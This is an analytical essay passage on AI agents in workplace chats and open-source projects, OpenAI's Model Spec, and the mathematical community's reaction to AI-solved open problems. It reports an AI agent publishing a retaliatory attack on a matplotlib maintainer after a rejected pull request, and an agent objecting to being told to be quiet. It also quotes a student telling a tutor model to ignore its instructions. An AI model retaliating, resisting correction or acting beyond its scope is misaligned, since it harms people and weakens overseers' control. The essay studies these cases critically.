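People's answers may depend on who will read them. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have withheld honest feedback because they feared losing their jobs or being monitored. In the payments team, the newcomer might ask for silence in order to look capable, then struggle through the night without help. The lead should therefore see only the combined answers, and the team should agree to keep the agent's record of who asked for help out of performance reviews. If the company won't promise that, the agent should tell the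 engineers before the interview starts.

Future members can't answer, although the choice may affect them most. Suppose the five engineers let the agent name the cause of every fault for two years, and then three of them leave. Their replacements might join a team where nobody can teach them to find faults. The original engineers had the right to decide how they worked, but they couldn't consent for people who hadn't joined yet.

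The simplest protection is for the standing rule to expire whenever someone joins, so that each new member gets an interview before the agent's next decision affects them. The team should also record why it chose the rule. A new colleague who reads "we gave answers while we were replacing the old software" can see that the reason may no longer apply. When the five first discuss the rule, someone should speak for the next person to join. The engineer who arrived three weeks ago probably remembers best what that person will need.

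## Agents in use and the rules they are given

Even if a team never discusses its agent's role, the developer has already given the agent some rules. OpenAI wrote most of the rules described below for an assistant with one user, and they are harder to apply when several people share it.

### ChatGPT in group chats

In November 2025, OpenAI began letting people bring ChatGPT into a conversation with friends or colleagues and invite up to 20 people by link. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT followed the conversation and decided from the context when to respond and when to stay quiet. Anyone could ask for a reply by mentioning "ChatGPT" in a message, and people could write custom instructions for each group.

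OpenAI suggested using these instructions to give background information or set a tone. A group could presumably also have written a standing rule, such as "wait until we ask for the answer". The announcement doesn't explain how ChatGPT judged the context or how often it judged well. Its examples include planning a weekend trip, choosing a restaurant and settling a friendly debate. People doing these things mostly want a good result, and few need the practice.

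ChatGPT didn't use anyone's personal memory in a group chat, so it couldn't reveal what a member had told it privately. But if the engineers' newcomer had told ChatGPT in private that they wanted to practise finding faults, they would have had to repeat this in front of everyone.

ChatGPT's group chats lasted less than eight months. From July 9, 2026, people could no longer create or join them, and existing chats would later become read-only. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says the change is meant to simplify the product and that OpenAI is still looking for ways to make ChatGPT more collaborative. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether people wanted an agent in their group.

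### What OpenAI's models may do without asking

OpenAI publishes the rules it intends its models to follow in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it added principles in September 2025 for agents that can take actions, such as booking a flight or changing a file. The main one is that an agent must act within an agreed scope of autonomy.

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) says a scope should specify which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop for approval. In one example, an agent planning a business trip to London proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, then asks the user to confirm before it books anything. An agent must stay within the scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, though it can ask for a wider one. The scope shouldn't be so narrow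 that the agent asks about every trivial step, because people may then start approving everything out of habit.

Every scope also has a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone agrees to a new one. The engineers might let their agent run searches on the test copy until six o'clock, but require it to ask before restarting anything. After a temporary withdrawal, by contrast, the agent starts contributing again when the time runs out. The difference makes sense because an unwanted message usually does less harm than an unwanted change to the system.

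A scope of this kind does little to protect the newcomer's chance to practice. The Spec's examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files, and the time and money a user loses while the model generates text, but not what someone might have learned by solving the problem. The engineers' agent could stay within its scope, change nothing, and still end the newcomer's search by posting the answer.

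The rules for conflicting instructions are also hard to apply to a group. The Spec gives OpenAI's fixed rules the most authority, followed by its other system rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally guidelines that the context can override. When two instructions have the same authority, the later one replaces the earlier one. This works well for one person who changes their mind. But if all five engineers in a chat count as users, the agent follows whoever wrote last. The team lead could write "let the newcomer try first", and another engineer could cancel that five minutes later by writing "just tell us".

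Changing an agent's scope of autonomy works differently, because the original user or the developer has to approve it. If the lead set the scope, the other four engineers couldn't widen it by asking later. A team would need to know which of these two rules applied to its agent's silence, and might reasonably not want either one.

Some of the Spec's rules protect people other than the user. The agent should prefer methods that cause little disruption to both users and non-users. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative. These rules could prevent some of the harm to bystanders that Yang and colleagues found in their simulations, but they don't cover how an agent should choose between group members who want different things.

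OpenAI has since changed the document. A notice of October 29, 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists the new version's five central values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version also adds guidance on human agency and revises the guidance on side effects, so the details above may have changed.

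The Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 version that its released models don't fully follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests to measure how closely they do. A model could pass every test of this kind and still leave people worse at their jobs, because the tests measure whether a model follows the rules, not how the rules affect people.

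### Who can tell an agent to withhold an answer

In one example in the October 2025 Spec, a developer sets up the model as an algebra tutor for a 14- or 15-year-old and tells it to give hints, not solutions. The student has to find the dimensions of a garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. When the student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model should decline and ask the student how they might turn the description into an equation.

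The model holds back here because the developer told it to, and a developer has more authority than a user. If a student asked the same question and no developer had set the model up as a tutor, it would normally have to answer. OpenAI says it makes as many rules as possible easy to override to keep its models from being paternalistic. The Spec lets the model assume that people have a weak preference for developing themselves, but this assumption can't override what they ask for.

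OpenAI gave a related reason in a 2026 explanation of the Spec. It wants its models to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy. The company aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't withhold a requested answer for someone's own good.

This limits paternalism by the model but not by whoever configures it. Most people would accept a school giving a student a tutor that refuses to do the homework. It is harder to accept an employer setting up an agent to coach a team of five adults, particularly if they can't switch the coaching off when payments fail.

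Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models sets a different test: whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the AI. The engineer on call may be happy never to search a log again. The newcomer may want the answer tonight but, on reflection, prefer to be able to find the next fault alone. The test is useful because it distinguishes these two people, who might send the agent the same message. But the agent has to guess what each would think on reflection unless they have told it, for instance in the opening interview.

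The test also covers only one person's reliance. In a shared chat, everyone sees the same answer at the same time, so an answer that suits the engineer on call may not suit the newcomer.

According to its release notes, OpenAI's October 2025 update discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI's rules on reliance mainly address these risks, so they wouldn't cover an engineer who has plenty of friends but asks the agent to diagnose every fault.

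### An agent in more than twenty teams

Rules can't show how colleagues react to an agent after months of working with it. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, an agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It could read their chats, documents and bug reports. It could also report bugs, schedule meetings, write documents and send people private messages unprompted. Over five months it produced more than 11,000 responses, about 27% of the messages in its conversations.

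In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams for an average of 45 minutes. Eleven were software engineers, and eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less. The researchers deliberately chose people with positive and negative opinions, so the interviews are good evidence of what kinds of problems occur but not of how common they are. All the authors work at Google and some of them built the agent, though its developers saw only anonymous quotations and the final findings.

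Team Agent was often wrong about what a conversation was for. It turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. It treated lively debates as conflicts and offered to arrange meetings, which colleagues then had to decline because neither wanted to meet. It once left a series of comments about contradictions between documents that were just successive versions, and the developers found many notifications the next morning. It also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs.

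The same initiative sometimes helped. One participant said the agent had uncovered a bug in a way that probably no person would have tried. In another team, a technical lead asked about design documents, and the agent found one that a colleague had sent a month earlier. The lead approved it. A team that stopped the agent from acting unprompted would have avoided the unwanted meetings but might have missed the bug.

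The agent could also discourage people from helping one another. One participant said that when the agent reacted to a problem they had posted in the chat, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with it, "but really it's the agent and they're not helping me at all". If the engineers' agent put a thumbs-up on the newcomer's unanswered question, the other four might think the question had been handled. An agent that plans to stay silent should therefore avoid small signs of attention too.

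Team Agent's developers had tried to get consent. Every member signed an agreement before the agent joined, and it was supposed to send private messages only to people on an approved list. One participant still complained that they couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to such messages. Qadri and colleagues note that much depends on how a team's administrator sets up and explains the list. People can sign a form and still be surprised by the agent's behaviour a month later, which gives the engineers a practical reason to review their rule.

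The five engineers would also need to be able to see the rule. One participant asked the agent to respond less often, and it agreed, but the participant did not know where it had stored the instruction or whether the instruction would last. A pinned message that all five engineers can read and edit would be easier to trust than an instruction in the agent's memory.

A lead on another team told Team Agent to "stop talking" in a shared channel. The agent replied privately that it preferred to get such feedback "offline". A colleague was impressed and took this as a sign that the agent had feelings. But people were already reluctant to send Lisa away from their video calls, and an agent that objects to being silenced gives them another reason to put up with it. When someone tells the engineers' agent to be quiet, it should confirm in a few words at most.

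The developers kept private conversations with Team Agent out of its memory for the group, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Some participants found this limiting. One compared the agent to a program manager, who might learn something in a private message and use it to handle a meeting better without repeating it. Another pointed out that even engineers can't always tell what they should share widely. An agent that knew the newcomer wanted to practise could step back without saying why, but the rest of the team might work out the reason from its behaviour.

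### Disagreement about deference

Participants disagreed about whether Team Agent should defer to people. One wanted it to challenge colleagues as a good program manager would, and didn't want it to be "really deferential". Another wanted it to chase people about unfinished tasks. A third was glad that it had sent a private message when their work drifted from the team's plan, but said that some people dislike an agent telling them what to do.

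Participants disagreed more about agents commenting on people's behaviour. One thought feedback was a manager's job and an agent should never give it. Another was alarmed when the agent privately criticised a colleague for a sarcastic joke. But a manager said an agent could be useful for pointing out the manager's own bad behaviour when nobody on the team was willing to.

A single setting for deference would therefore be too crude. A team might want its agent to mention a missed deadline but not to comment on people's tone. The engineers might let the agent say that nobody has tested the network theory, but forbid it to tell the newcomer to be more confident.

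The same manager thought that people should keep some responsibilities so they can "get better at it, and take on more ownership and advance in their career". Another participant wanted people to keep making the decisions because their employer pays them to do that. A third liked the idea of agents freeing people to work on strategy, but worried that people would become dispensable if agents gradually took over the critical work. These opinions show that some workers themselves want to keep work for people, but they are individual views, and the study didn't measure whether anyone's skills improved or declined.

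Several participants wanted an agent to earn its freedom to act. One said of Team Agent, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Another team treated it like a new employee and gave it low-risk tasks inside the team's own chat, where they could correct its mistakes. Qadri and colleagues recommend starting an agent with limits like these and relaxing them as it proves competent, but they haven't tested this approach.

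An agent's competence at one task may be a poor guide to its competence at another. One participant noted that agents can be great at debugging and still "get all the social norms wrong", a combination that is rare in people. If the engineers' agent correctly diagnosed ten faults in a row, the team would have good reason to trust its eleventh diagnosis, but no more reason than before to trust its judgement of when to share it. They could track that separately by noting after each fault whether the agent had spoken too early, too late or at about the right time.

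The participants also thought the agent had changed how people talked. Some felt watched, and one suspected that their team was using its chat less. The researchers relied on people's own accounts and didn't check message counts, so they can't confirm that chat use fell. The company's staff are also unusually interested in new technology, and people elsewhere might be less patient with the agent.

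### The pull request to matplotlib

Unlike Team Agent's colleagues, the maintainers of matplotlib had no warning when an AI agent from outside the project sent them a pull request (a proposed code change) in February 2026. The change was meant to make the software faster. It addressed an issue (an entry in the project's public list of bugs and tasks) that the maintainers had reserved for human newcomers, and they closed the request. The agent then published an attack on one of the maintainers, for which it later apologised.

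The June 2026 version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* allows people to use AI to understand the existing code, get ideas for a solution, or translate and proofread what they write. It doesn't allow agents to interact with the project directly by opening issues, submitting pull requests or posting comments. Under the guide, people also shouldn't use AI to solve problems they couldn't solve themselves, or submit AI output they don't fully understand. The maintainers may have reworded some of this after February.

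The rule is stricter for newcomers' issues, where the maintainers close any AI-generated pull request. The project labels these tasks "good first issue" because they are well documented, don't require a deep understanding of the software and aren't urgent. The maintainers close the AI-generated pull requests because they hope that people who start with these tasks will stay and contribute more.

An agent that completes one of these tasks also takes it away from someone else. The project doesn't assign issues, so contributors claim one by opening a pull request. The guide tells newcomers to check that nobody else has done so before they start. An agent could claim a dozen tasks in an afternoon that might each have taken a beginner a few days.

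The maintainers turned such work away for three main reasons. They wanted newcomers to learn by doing the tasks, they had limited time to review code, and they wanted to protect the community, which depends on people who take part in good faith and can answer for what they submit.

### Whether only the code should count

The agent argued that the maintainers should judge a contribution only by the quality of its code. This argument has some merit, because everyone who draws charts with matplotlib benefits equally from faster software whether a person or an agent wrote it. If the agent's change was correct, closing the request left users with slower code for longer. Most of those users will never contribute to the project, and they had no say in the decision to give up speed to train newcomers.

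But even someone who cared only about code would have to consider who will write the project's future code. Suppose reviewing the agent's change takes an hour, and helping a newcomer with the same task takes three. If one newcomer in 20 stays and contributes another 100 hours of work, the average is five hours per newcomer, which easily justifies the two extra hours of help. If only one in 100 stays, the average is one hour, and accepting the agent's change would save the maintainers time. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement depends partly on how many people who complete a first issue are still contributing a year later, which the project could measure.

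The delay also does little harm, because the maintainers choose tasks that aren't urgent. D is therefore small in the earlier inequality, so stepping back is worthwhile even if L is modest. The case would be different if the agent had found a serious security flaw, because the maintainers would want to know quickly, although the agent's operator could still report it.

Someone also has to assess the code's quality by checking that the change is correct, that it doesn't break anything else and that the speed gain is real. An agent can produce requests faster than volunteers can review them, so a rule requiring maintainers to judge every request on its merits would let agents decide how the maintainers use their time.

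If no newcomer takes a reserved issue for a year, the policy has delayed an improvement and taught nobody anything. The maintainers could remove the label after a few months and let an experienced contributor do the task, with ideas from AI if they liked. The rules are also hard to enforce. The maintainers ask contributors to disclose AI use, but they can't easily tell whether someone could have solved a problem without it, and they may sometimes reject a beginner's own work because it looks generated.

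### Where the agent could have read, asked or stepped back

The agent had several chances to avoid the conflict before it published anything:

| Moment | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| Choosing a task | Read the label on the issue and the project's rules, then left the task for a newcomer |
| Before submitting | Had its operator ask the maintainers whether they wanted the change |
| When the maintainers closed the request | Accepted the decision and stopped |
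| When it disagreed with the decision | Explained its objection to its operator, who could decide whether to raise it with the project |
| Before publishing | Had its operator read the post, or criticised the rule without attacking a person |

Asking is harder here than it is for the engineers' agent. The June 2026 rules don't allow agents to post comments, so an agent can't ask the maintainers anything without breaking the rule it is asking about. A person has to ask instead, and the operator could have done so in the project's chat room or at its monthly meeting for new contributors. An agent that can't reach its operator should treat the lack of permission as a no.

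Stepping back after the maintainers closed the request would have been the easiest option. They had made their wishes clear, nobody was in danger, and the agent had no further work to do. The attack did not make the software faster, and dealing with it took up more of the time the maintainers were trying to save.

Publishing was also the hardest step to undo, because people who read the attack might never see any apology. OpenAI's October 2025 rules would have prohibited the post on several grounds, since they require models to avoid irreversible side effects, stay within an agreed scope and not act as enforcers of morality. An agent that believes someone has treated it unfairly can easily mistake retaliation for a defence of principle, so banning moral enforcement is safer than asking the agent to judge whether its complaint is justified.

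How much the case shows about the agent depends on how its operator instructed and supervised it. If the operator asked for the attack, the agent was a tool that one person used against another. If the operator gave it broad instructions and left it alone, the main failure was a lack of supervision. In either case, matplotlib's rules make the contributor responsible for the result, and an agent can't carry that responsibility in any useful sense. It doesn't lose a reputation it needs for its next job, and banning its account may not stop the operator from starting another.

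Wikipedia's approval process for bots deals with the same problem but lets useful bots in. Matplotlib's ban takes much less work to run, because nobody has to organise trials or supervise bots. It suits a small group of volunteers who are short of time, and it gives newcomers a protection that Wikipedia's process doesn't specifically offer. But the ban also turns away agents that would have behaved well.

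### What one incident can show

The matplotlib case shows that an agent can respond to a rejection by attacking the person who made it. Before February 2026, an agent's designer might have considered this too far-fetched to plan for. The case can also help reveal gaps in a project's rules, such as having no accepted way for an agent to ask a question.

This single case can't show how often agents retaliate when their work is rejected. If one agent retaliated out of 100 whose work was rejected that month, projects would have a serious problem, but one out of 100,000 would be very rare. The case also can't show what caused the attack, because nobody ran the same agent again with different instructions or a more attentive operator.

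People also hear about cases like this because they are dramatic. An agent that reads "good first issue", works out that the task is meant for someone else and moves on leaves no pull request, argument or blog post. To find out how often agents do this, researchers would have to look at agents' logs or set up test projects with reserved tasks and count how many agents leave them alone.

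## How mathematicians answered AI systems that solve open problems

The maintainers of matplotlib could reject an AI agent's work and keep a task for newcomers, but mathematicians can't control who works on an open problem, a question that nobody has answered yet. In 2026, AI companies used their models to solve many of these problems. Mathematicians responded with public statements, surveys and an advisory group to try to say what part they wanted AI to play in their field.

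### A declaration, a race and a protest

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June, asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for every result, and keep publishing in peer-reviewed venues. It also warns that companies may favour problems because AI can solve them, and that the changes AI brings often affect students and early-career mathematicians most. It asks mathematicians to consider whether protecting their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results", but it doesn't ask companies to leave any problem alone. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it by late August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

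In August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company aims to give scientists and mathematicians tools that speed up discovery. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a much bigger result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody had known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a flow that does break down, although it starts at rest and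 the force on it is smooth.

OpenAI had started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It set agents to work on all the open ones and later concentrated on Navier–Stokes. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached a solution 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

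The rumours turned out to concern Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI acknowledged that they solved it first. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It can't rule out that data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison (2026) quotes, warned more broadly that people have less reason to share promising ideas if a rumour about someone's project can set off a massive AI effort to finish it first.

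On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected to "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports their warning that the companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. One of the medallists, James Maynard, told NPR that the episode could have shown how well people and AI work together, but had become a "scrappy, messy battle". He was therefore objecting to how OpenAI had taken part, and not simply to an AI solving the problem.

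### Asking after the problems were solved

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) acknowledges that the nine are not a representative sample of mathematicians and that companies can ignore their advice.

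AGMAI's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing many results that the company said its internal model had produced. The group used a form on its website to ask the mathematical community what responsible release would mean when a company has announced that many results exist but has given no details. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September, eight days after the group's launch, and reports more than 600 replies.

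This was a quick way to hear from a lot of people, but the 600 respondents were self-selected. They had to hear about the form and have time to fill it in that week, and anyone who thought it pointless to advise OpenAI had little reason to reply. By comparison, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the medallists' statement by 22 September, according to Hairer. AGMAI says that a "clear plurality" of respondents, which could be less than half, supported its recommendations.

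OpenAI's model had already solved the problems, so mathematicians could influence only the release. OpenAI had also said that the group would not advise it on the pace of its internal work in mathematics. Similarly, if the engineers' agent had found the causes of a dozen faults and then asked whether the team wanted the answers in the chat or in a document, the reply would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the engineers had wanted the agent to look for the causes.

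AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use, and explained how to release results if they continued. The request to stop comes before the numbered recommendations, so it isn't clear whether a plurality of respondents supported it too. Giving both kinds of advice is risky because a company can follow only the advice about release and still say that it listened to mathematicians.

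Hairer thought that risk was worth taking. He argued that if mathematicians refused to tell companies how to do better, they could hardly complain about the results. Jerome Buzzi, a mathematician, replied in a comment on Hairer's post that if the companies had cared about the usual standards, they could easily have hired academics to teach them. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A boycott would deprive the company of expert help, but it couldn't keep the company from working on any particular problem, because OpenAI could still read the published literature and test its models without anyone's cooperation.

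### What AGMAI recommended and what OpenAI did

AGMAI thought that when somebody fully understands a paper, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. It gave more detailed advice about proofs that nobody understands yet. In its view, a company that publishes such a proof should take responsibility for making sure that people come to understand it, but should not direct their work.

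On 6 October, a week after this advice, OpenAI put its results online. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, counted 722 manuscripts. According to the Hindustan Times, they covered hundreds of problems and included advances related to three of the remaining Millennium problems. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The table compares AGMAI's requests with OpenAI's actions before and after the advice.

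| What AGMAI asked companies to do | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Announced three more results on 26 October |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, but kept one of the later proofs private |
| Find and cite earlier work that contains the same ideas | Failed to cite relevant work properly in two of its August results |
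| Rewrite proofs in the style of a normal mathematical paper | Published a 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in September that experts found very hard to read |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own website to announce the August and September results |
| Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | For Navier–Stokes, gave the time and the amount of text generated, and offered to show Alpöge and Buckmaster the prompts, but did not name the model or give a cost |
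| Formalise proofs where possible, and say which ones lack this check | Supplied Lean code for Navier–Stokes and for many of the October manuscripts |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many similar ones its models failed to solve | For Navier–Stokes, explained its choice and said it had tried all the open Millennium problems |
| Fund work on understanding the proofs, through independent nonprofits | Offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to ChatGPT before the advice |

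The August and September entries cover the time before OpenAI received AGMAI's advice, so they show only what AGMAI was reacting to. The free access helps people use OpenAI's product, but AGMAI wanted companies to pay for mathematicians to make sense of the proofs.

OpenAI published the October manuscripts quickly, many with Lean code, but it kept announcing results from models that outsiders couldn't use. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, mathematicians complained that the companies weren't keeping their promises to be more transparent. It is less clear whether OpenAI ignored the request to stop testing, because its models may have produced the three later results before 29 September.

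Some of AGMAI's requests also make others harder to meet. A company that releases a proof as soon as possible has less time to find earlier work, rewrite the argument and check it. AGMAI accepts that formalisation can take too long and asks companies to state clearly what they have and haven't formalised.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found while working with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he released no traditional paper, only 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians said that several Lean checkers had confirmed every step.

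The table gives the status of the main claims at the time of these reports.

| Claim | Who announced it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A Navier–Stokes flow can break down | OpenAI, 8 September | Mathematicians believed it was correct; the Lean code doesn't match the written paper |
| Hundreds of other results | OpenAI, 6 October | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI says the others could contain errors |
| The Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, holds in every dimension | OpenAI, 26 October | OpenAI released the proof for experts to study |
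| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems, is false | OpenAI, 26 October | OpenAI released the proof for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles and forces, is mathematically sound | OpenAI, 26 October | The 1,147-page proof was private, and a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced before releasing it |
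| A stronger Navier–Stokes result | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November | The authors' own claim |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge, 20 November | Independent mathematicians ran several Lean checkers on the full proof |

OpenAI's Yang–Mills claim relates to another Millennium problem, which asks both whether the theory is sound and whether it has a mass gap. A proof that the theory is sound would not by itself settle the mass gap question. A summary above Roberts's article, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, says that some of the 6 October papers needed correction or withdrawal, but this is weak evidence because the newspaper labels the summary as AI-generated.

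Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. The draft was more than 900 pages long, and he had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo said it was far from ready. If the proof is correct, Masullo will have spent years on a problem that someone else solved first, although the two proofs may contain different ideas.

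A Lean checker confirms that each step in the code follows from earlier ones, but not that the code matches the accompanying paper. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that OpenAI's code and paper for Navier–Stokes don't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone working through the paper might therefore be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

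People can also learn very little from a correct proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who uses AI in his own research, told NPR in September that the Navier–Stokes paper "doesn't teach us much", though he thinks the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify his Riemann proof enormously. Until they do, mathematicians are like a payments team whose system started working again after a change nobody can explain. The team could stop there if it needed only a working system, but mathematicians want to know why a result is true.

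### What early-career mathematicians said

Most of the public statements came from people with secure jobs. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, who face the greatest career risks. About 85% were graduate students. The respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and the majority worked in pure mathematics. The survey covered:

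- **Careers:** whether they had considered changing their plans because of AI, whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and whether AI would make it harder to get a tenure-track job.
- **Use of AI:** how much they used it, for which tasks, which models they used, who paid, and whether they enjoyed it.
- **Research:** how they would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on, and how AI had affected their motivation and their growth as mathematicians.
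- **The future of the field:** what they liked about mathematics, which concerns worried them significantly, and whether they would still want the career if explaining proofs became its main creative task.
- **Wider opinions:** how far they considered ethical issues beyond mathematics, what they thought of the medallists' statement, whether their department was doing enough, and how they felt about AI in mathematics overall.

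The researchers were particularly struck that 69.9% of the 266 people who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics said they had become less likely to do so over the last couple of months. Among respondents with AI subscriptions, 62% paid for them themselves. People with different opinions of AI agreed most in their concerns about its effects beyond mathematics, the strain on reviewers, and unequal access to computing power.

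The 69.9% is easy to overinterpret. The question was only about the direction of the change, so someone whose chance of staying had fallen from 90% to 85% counted the same as someone who had decided to leave. It also didn't mention AI. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, because the previous question was about it, but some may have been worried about funding or their own research.

The sample wasn't random either. Brandenberger and colleagues asked mathematicians at other universities to pass the survey on, and it spread by word of mouth and through group chats. Nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. Those who were upset about AI may have been more likely to respond, and the survey couldn't count people who had already left mathematics. It ran from 17 September to 8 October, so almost everyone replied before OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts. The researchers call the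 survey an informal temperature check.

The written comments are more useful for understanding how an AI solution can affect people. One respondent had lost the incentive to work on at least two projects because an AI might solve a well-known problem after they had spent months on it. Expecting an AI to solve a problem soon can be enough to discourage people from working on it. Another respondent's first paper came from simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed. An AI could now do them easily, but doing them gave the respondent a research project and a mentor who helped throughout the PhD.

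Other comments were positive. People said AI helped them understand papers faster and find known results in long textbooks. One was glad to see answers to questions they had wondered about, but missed struggling with a problem. Another said that AI's suggestions kept them from getting stuck, but that after seeing five ideas, it was hard to look for a sixth. One respondent wasn't very worried about AI taking over this part of the work, because they "just wanted to know" and discovering things first had never been the main point.

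In *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) asked mathematicians six or 14 open questions, depending on the version, and posted the answers publicly so that people could read them in detail. A commenter wanted an anonymous multiple-choice survey instead, because they couldn't tell what mathematicians thought beyond the few who were vocal. Hagen agreed that such a survey would be valuable and understood that others were planning one with social scientists. Like the early-career survey and AGMAI's form, his questionnaire can't show what most mathematicians want.

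### Whether anyone can reserve an open problem

People who object to the companies' approach see open problems as a way to produce understanding. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze as saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes human understanding as the real product of the work, and theorems and proofs as its residue. In an interview before the Riemann announcement, Tao said that mathematicians value a problem like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect that solving it will require a new kind of mathematics.

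On this view, an unrequested solution can do harm even if it is correct. People learn which ideas fail by trying them, and students learn to do research by solving small problems that others would find easy. One survey respondent compared reading an AI's proof to crossing a bridge between two mountains without having touched the walls of the valley below. A solution also makes partial results harder to publish, and students need those publications when they apply for jobs.

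These arguments describe what mathematicians would lose, but they don't show that a profession has a right to keep everyone else away from a question. Anyone may try an open problem, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered money to encourage people to do so. There has always been a risk that someone else would prove the theorem a PhD student was working on. Mathematicians sometimes ask around before starting on a problem to avoid competing, but this is a courtesy and gives nobody a right to the problem. Governments also fund much of this research, and taxpayers might reasonably prefer a quicker answer.

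In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" based on who proved a result first and how much each person has published. They find the growth of mathematical knowledge extremely exciting, though they acknowledge its downsides. They think mathematicians will still need to choose questions and to interpret and explain results. They would assess job candidates partly through talks, discussions and oral exams, because a paper no longer shows how much its author understands. They also respect people who choose not to use AI.

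How much others benefit from a solution depends on the problem. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, computer scientists have a reason to look for faster algorithms they might have thought impossible. The case for a practical benefit is weaker for Navier–Stokes, because engineers already use the equations and a "yes" or "no" won't improve an aircraft. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could provide new tools for understanding fluids, which might lead to better models of turbulence. That benefit depends on people understanding the solution, so it supports AGMAI's demand for readable proofs as much as a fast release.

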